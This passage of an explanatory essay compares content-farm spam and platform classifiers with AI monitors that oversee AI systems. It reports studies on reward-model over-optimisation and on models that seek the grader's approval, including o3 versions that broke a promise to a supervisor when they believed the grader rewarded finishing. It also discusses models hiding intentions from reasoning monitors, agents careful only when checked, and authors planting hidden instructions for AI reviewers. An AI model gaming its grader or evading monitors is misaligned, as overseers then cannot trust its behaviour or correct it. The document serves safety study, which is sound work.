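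Dividing the credit more evenly removes the reason to leapfrog. Dekel and colleagues prove that the competition always settles under a linear rule, in which a publisher's share rises steadily as its document gets closer to the answer relative to the others. But the proof requires the system to use every publisher's document. Real systems retrieve only a few, so the guarantee no longer holds, because a small edit can push a document into or out of the selected group.

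In simulations with five publishers, winner-takes-all competition almost never settled, while the linear rule and a smoother version of winner-takes-all settled reliably when the system used all five documents. However, winner-takes-all usually gave users more relevant answers and citations, though it left publishers worse off because they had to make drastic changes. When the system relied entirely on the publishers' documents, winner-takes-all produced the least relevant answers.

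The simulations also show that the more the publishers' documents shape the answer, the less relevant the answer is to the question. This is worrying for questions that a language model can't answer from its own knowledge, such as which of this month's phones to buy. The model behind the simulations doesn't measure truth, though. It measures relevance as a distance between documents, so a well-targeted lie counts as highly relevant. Like several of the earlier models, it also limits each publisher to one document.

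### Better pages or better disguises?

Spam pages have come to look more like legitimate ones over the past twenty years. Hidden keywords gave way to networks of links, then to commissioned articles and review sites, and some spam now sits on the websites of real institutions. One could call this a success because an eHow article on planting tomatoes is more useful than a page of invisible keywords, and Google's Panda update pushed eHow's owner, Demand Media, to hire people who knew the subject. If a publisher has to produce good work to pass as a good publisher, its motives don't matter.

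But legitimate publishers have also become more like the farms. Magazines were the most common kind of new site to enter the top 30 in the study by Bevendorff and colleagues, who concluded that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable site was a lucrative business. When two of the researchers independently classified the most common sites, they disagreed seven times over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. Search Engine Journal's *Google Responds To Evidence Of Reviews Algorithm Bias* reports that HouseFresh, a small review site, has accused large publishers of ranking highly by pretending to have tested products. HouseFresh competes with those publishers, but its accusation is consistent with the study's findings.

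Whether convergence is good depends on whether faking a signal costs about as much as earning it. A farm that pays a gardener to write about tomatoes gets an article with real expertise behind it. But an honest reviewer might spend $3,000 buying and testing air purifiers, while a farm could generate a convincing imitation of the review, including photographs, for a dollar. If Google rewards signs of hands-on testing that it can't verify, the honest reviewer has to earn $3,000 in commission to break even, and the farm can publish a similar review for every product on sale.

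By this test, the updates of 2011 and 2012 were mostly successes, because competent writing was still expensive and therefore still a sign of quality. Generative AI has since made competent writing nearly free, so signals that depend on it now indicate little about quality, and convergence looks more like a failure. Signals that depend on scarce things, such as a long record of satisfied readers, have held up better, which is why spammers try to buy or borrow them.

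### Why search is harder than email

Gyöngyi and colleagues thought that deciding what counts as spam was subjective for both email and the web, although most people could agree on the blatant cases. Email recipients still mostly agree about what is unwanted, but web spam has become harder for users to recognize. Someone who searches for "best anvils" wants a page about anvils, and a content farm's list of ten anvils provides one. The searcher might read it, buy an anvil and never learn that the third page of results had a better review, so a click on a farm's page looks much like a click on a good one.

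A search engine also has to replace the pages it removes from its results, whereas an email filter can block every spam message and leave the inbox empty. Suppose five of the top ten results come from farms, and so do half of the pages ranked below them. If the search engine removes the five farm pages, two or three of the five replacements will also come from farms, on average. Improving on that requires enough good pages on the subject, and the people who make those pages have less reason to continue if farms keep taking their readers.

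People choose to play what farms upload to video and music platforms, and recommendation feeds never run out, so each removed item makes room for another. The history of search spam therefore suggests that farms will suffer sudden losses after major changes to ranking or payment rules, then partly recover, and that the surviving farms will look more and more like ordinary channels. The political network that hired actors to read AI-written scripts on YouTube had already moved partly in this direction.

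## What follows for AI monitors that check other AI systems?

An AI developer is in a stronger position than a platform, as long as it doesn't train its models to satisfy the monitor it relies on. A monitor is an AI system that checks another AI system's outputs, actions or internal activity for misbehaviour, such as a coding agent deleting a test that its program fails. The monitored AI takes the place of the content farm. The monitor scores each case, as a platform's classifier does, and the developer chooses a threshold for acting.

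A monitored AI can learn to evade its monitor without a motive like the farm operator's desire for money, because the developer's own training process can supply the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the monitor contributes to the score, training will tend to favour whatever the monitor misses, just as the farm in the earlier example ended up using the one template that the classifier caught only half the time.

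### Training pressure and selection pressure

A monitor creates training pressure on a model when its score is part of the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. It creates selection pressure when the score is not part of the reward but developers keep only the versions of the model that pass the monitor.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent. Ten behave well, six misbehave in ways the monitor recognises, and four misbehave in ways it doesn't. Discarding the six usefully reduces the share of misbehaving versions from 50% to 29%. But the monitor misses all four that remain, so if the developer used it to test only the versions they had kept, they would find no misbehaviour.

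If the developer tests versions drawn at random and stops at the first one that passes, the chance that it misbehaves is 29% whether the search took one attempt or five, so testing more versions doesn't by itself increase the risk. The risk can increase when engineers adjust the training after each failure until the monitor stops flagging the model. They are doing by hand what reinforcement learning does automatically, and some of their adjustments may remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour.

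Using a monitor for selection reveals much less about it than using it for training. Twenty pass-or-fail results contain at most 20 bits of information, while a training run could use the monitor's scores on a million attempts. Training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

Selection can also favour inconsistent behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to the copies or successive versions of an agent, such as an assistant that can either send a document or withhold it. All the copies in a generation face the same conditions, and in the harshest case only those that take the rewarded action survive. If people reward sending in 80% of generations and withholding in 20%, an agent whose copies always send will die out the first time people reward withholding. The agent that multiplies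 fastest in the long run sends 80% of the time.

If the other 20% were the generations in which a monitor checked for leaks, selection would favour an agent that was careful only a fifth of the time. The effect should be weaker with real developers, who don't discard every copy that withholds a document unnecessarily. But the risk is still a reason to apply the same checks to every version instead of running an occasional strict check.

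### When the judge's score becomes the target

The best-known measurements of training pressure come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model to score well on one of them, and used the large model to check whether the answers had really improved.

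The results showed over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law. The large model's score, used as the true score, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept rising.

Gao and his colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the model still gives every answer as often as it did before, and it grows as the answers become less like the original ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score from reinforcement learning is

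R = d(α − β log d).

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks one. The gain is then

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In both formulas, α reflects how much of the early progress is real, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation undoes it. Both depend on the judge. The table below uses best-of-n sampling with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the judge's own score equals d.

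| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The true gain peaks when the judge chooses from about 150 answers. With 24 million to choose from, the answer it picks would be no better on average than the model's first answer, despite having the highest score in the table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

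Best-of-n sampling is a form of selection, but of answers instead of model versions. It moves along the curve very slowly, since doubling d from its value at 100 answers would take about 5 million answers. In reinforcement learning, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so doubling it takes about twice as many steps. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. Still, a developer that picks the best of 20 versions is probably applying far less pressure than one that puts the monitor's score into the reward.

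Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because the answers become unlike those the judge learned from, the same distribution shift that farms cause for platform classifiers. For example, a judge might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. In a simple model where true quality and the judge's errors vary equally, half of any increase in the judge's score is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the judge's but never drops.

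Retraining the judge should help with this problem. If developers retrain it on fresh comparisons so that optimisation proceeds in k equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of

βd log k.

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. But retraining doesn't fix ordinary noise, and the calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every stage. Like the theory of when platform retraining settles, it doesn't account for an opponent that changes how it responds.

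Larger judges were harder to over-optimise against. The size of the language model made little difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

Some training methods learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

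### How many examples does a judge need?

Platforms can learn from millions of removed videos, whereas a developer may have only a few confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of training data limits useful optimisation. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

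where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation stops helping and may start to do harm.

The test used judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results well even when about a third of the labels were deliberately made wrong, although a version without the square root fitted almost as well.

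Having a thousand times more data would help a developer less than one might expect. A developer with little data is therefore at less of a disadvantage, but collecting more labels is also less likely to make heavy training against a monitor safe.

The formula can't safely be extended to a dozen examples, though, because Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Both experiments also used ordinary answers, which are easy to collect, whereas a monitor for sabotage might have to learn from millions of records of normal work and 12 of sabotage. Developers can train a model to misbehave and use its behaviour as extra examples, but a monitor that recognises staged sabotage may not recognise real sabotage.

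### Learning to please the grader

Over-optimisation can happen even when a model has no information about its judge. A model with that information could infer what the judge rewards and aim for it, which is called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model aiming for the judge's approval and one aiming to do the task properly behave identically whenever the judge rewards proper work.

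To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

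They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that didn't include safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The trend was similar in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described harmless preferences such as quotation mark style. The later versions sided more with the grader, but their preferences between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

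Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, so the 9% figure is partly reassuring. A model that believes the monitor rewards honesty will usually be honest while it thinks it is being watched. But its good behaviour then reveals little about what it would do unobserved. Similarly, when a farm follows YouTube's payment rules for the money, its compliance reveals little about what it would do if YouTube weren't checking.

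The effect seen in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, or its training may have differed in other ways. The finding means that reinforcement learning doesn't always turn a model into a reward-seeker, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

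### How the habit could spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that act on a trait. They argue that developers can address the root cause of misaligned traits only if they identify the pressures that make those traits more common. Variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

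If a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, training can reinforce a task-specific trick up to 10,000 times. If those attempts are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, each such trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the strategy of working out what the grader checks could still be reinforced 10,000 times. This is awkward for developers because varied training also helps make models useful.

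The hypothesis comes from a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very unlikely at first. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety needed grows by roughly the same factor.

The starting frequency also affects how long a behaviour takes to spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. If π is the share of attempts that show a behaviour and g is its advantage in reward, then the log-odds L = log[π/(1 − π)] change at a rate of

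dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that sets the speed of training. If the advantage stays the same, solving this equation shows that a behaviour takes about 8 times as long to reach half of all attempts from 1% as it does from 10%. From 0.1%, it takes about 76 times as long. Doubling the advantage only halves the time. A related equation in the report predicted gains in reward across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79, which supports the general approach but doesn't test these particular figures.

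A model usually has to produce a behaviour at least occasionally before training can reinforce it, so developers may benefit more from making an unwanted behaviour rare before reinforcement learning begins than from slightly reducing its reward. Content farms are less constrained, because an operator can copy a competitor's successful format overnight. But language models are trained on text describing many behaviours, so few of these behaviours start with a probability of exactly zero.

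Motives other than reward-seeking could also spread this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do well under selection. For example, a model that wanted developers to deploy it would also have a reason to look good to a monitor. The post describes it as far from certain that such motives will emerge, and notes that some training techniques can help well-intentioned models compete with them.

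### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Scholarly publishing is an intermediate case. Like content farms and platforms, authors and journals are separate parties with different interests, but AI can now do much of the work on both sides. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings together 230 publications and institutional records about this contest.

They describe a sequence that resembles the history of content farms. AI makes papers easier to produce, so submissions grow faster than the number of human reviewers. Journals and conferences then use AI to help with reviewing, and authors learn what AI reviewers rate highly. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Journals and conferences have responded with new rules and detection tools, which authors may try to evade. Eventually, papers and reviews from one round can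 become training data for the AI systems used in the next.

There is strong evidence that production has grown and that AI is used in reviewing, including in a large official trial at the AAAI-26 conference. Controlled studies have shown that authors can improve an AI reviewer's verdict without improving the science. There is much less evidence about how authors adapt once venues introduce new rules, so nobody knows yet whether this contest will settle.

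An author who can use the same AI reviewer as the conference could generate 100 versions of a paper and submit the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The conference would see only that version, whereas YouTube can learn from a farm's failed uploads. Such selection would make the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary papers a poor guide to its accuracy on papers optimised for it. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can query them and adapt.

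A score can rise without manipulation. For example, a clearer introduction may earn a paper a better review because it helps the reviewer understand the work, even though the experiments are unchanged. Platforms face a similar difficulty in telling whether a content farm has improved its videos or only disguised them better.

Authors also have more to lose than most farms. They publish under their own names, and a scandal can damage a career, whereas a farm can buy another account for a few dollars. But that risk deters authors only if somebody checks the evidence behind a paper, and Wang and colleagues find that checking evidence still takes a lot of effort, while writing papers and reviews now takes little.

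### How is a developer's position different?

Compared with a platform, a developer has several advantages and some serious disadvantages.

| Difference from a platform | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the model's training and release | Helps |
| It can keep a monitor out of training | Helps |
| It can read the model's internal activity | Helps |
| A false alarm often costs only a delay | Helps |
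| It may have few caught cases to learn from | Hurts |
| One miss may be very costly | Hurts |
| The monitor and the model may share blind spots | Hurts |
| All copies of a model can change at once | Hurts, unless the developer tests the new version first |

The developer's largest advantage is that it controls both the monitor and the model being monitored. It can stop training the model, whereas a platform can't stop content farms from learning. The model may still adapt within a task or through any memory it keeps, but otherwise its response to the monitor stays fixed. Its sensitivity to changes in the monitor, ε, is therefore close to zero, well within the range in which retraining settles. The developer can also withdraw a model directly, while the companies that fought spam needed banks to cut off the spammers' income.

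This advantage lasts only until the next model, which may respond differently, much as farms do when they get a better video generator. Farms would probably adopt a new trick at different times, giving the platform some warning, but a single update can give every copy of an AI model the same weakness. The developer can test the update before release, which a platform can't do with a farm's next batch of videos.

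A developer can also reserve one monitor for checking finished models and never use its score as a training reward. A platform can't hide its classifier from farms this way, because they see the result of every upload. But engineers can easily weaken the separation. If they reject 30 versions because the reserved monitor flagged them, and adjust the training each time, the monitor has influenced the final model even though its score was never used as a reward.

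AI developers can read a model's internal activity, which gives them a kind of evidence that platforms lack. YouTube can see a farm's videos and upload times but not the operator's plans. A developer can record the numbers a neural network computes as it runs, and another system can check them for patterns associated with deception. Those patterns may be harder for a model to control than its words, though penalizing them during training could make them unreliable too.

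Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer among AI actions than content-farm material is among uploads. If agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch nine harmful actions and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would be below 1%. A platform with that precision would punish about 110 honest creators for every farm it caught. A developer might only have to delay some tasks while a person or another model checks them, which could be acceptable, so the developer can use a lower threshold for flagging than a platform could.

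A missed farm video usually does little harm, so a platform can judge its defences by their average performance, but a single missed action by an AI agent could destroy a company's records. As with a farm's uploads, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions will probably miss at least one of 100 independent attempts. If copies of the same model behave alike, the monitor might instead catch every attempt for months and then start missing all of them.

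Adding a second monitor helps less if it is similar to the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they are copies of the same system. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, together they miss about 5.3%, so the second monitor catches about half of what the first misses instead of nine-tenths.

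A monitor can have the same blind spots as the model it checks, because developers may build both from the same base model or train them on much of the same data. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as a coding agent may approve the agent's faulty work, even if neither is concealing anything. A monitor from another company might have different blind spots, but AI companies train on similar material, so they could still overlap.

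### How far do developers trust monitors now?

Anthropic said in December 2026 that its tools for reading a model's internal activity were not yet a primary line of defence. Such tools can still be useful as an extra check.

If other checks miss 10% of harmful actions and an activity monitor catches half of those, the overall miss rate falls to 5%. The same monitor used alone might miss far more. Google's S-CTS also combines two kinds of evidence, but it requires both, which helps avoid false positives. A developer who wants to avoid misses may instead act on either signal.

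Reading a model's written reasoning has limits too. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A monitor that looked only for mentions of the grader would have missed at least a sixth of the transcripts with such actions, even if every transcript that mentioned the grader also contained one. The researchers therefore preferred to measure how behaviour changed when the model's beliefs changed. Developers can do this before release, but it requires training extra copies of the model and running hundreds of tests, so it can't replace a monitor that has to judge an action before the agent takes it.
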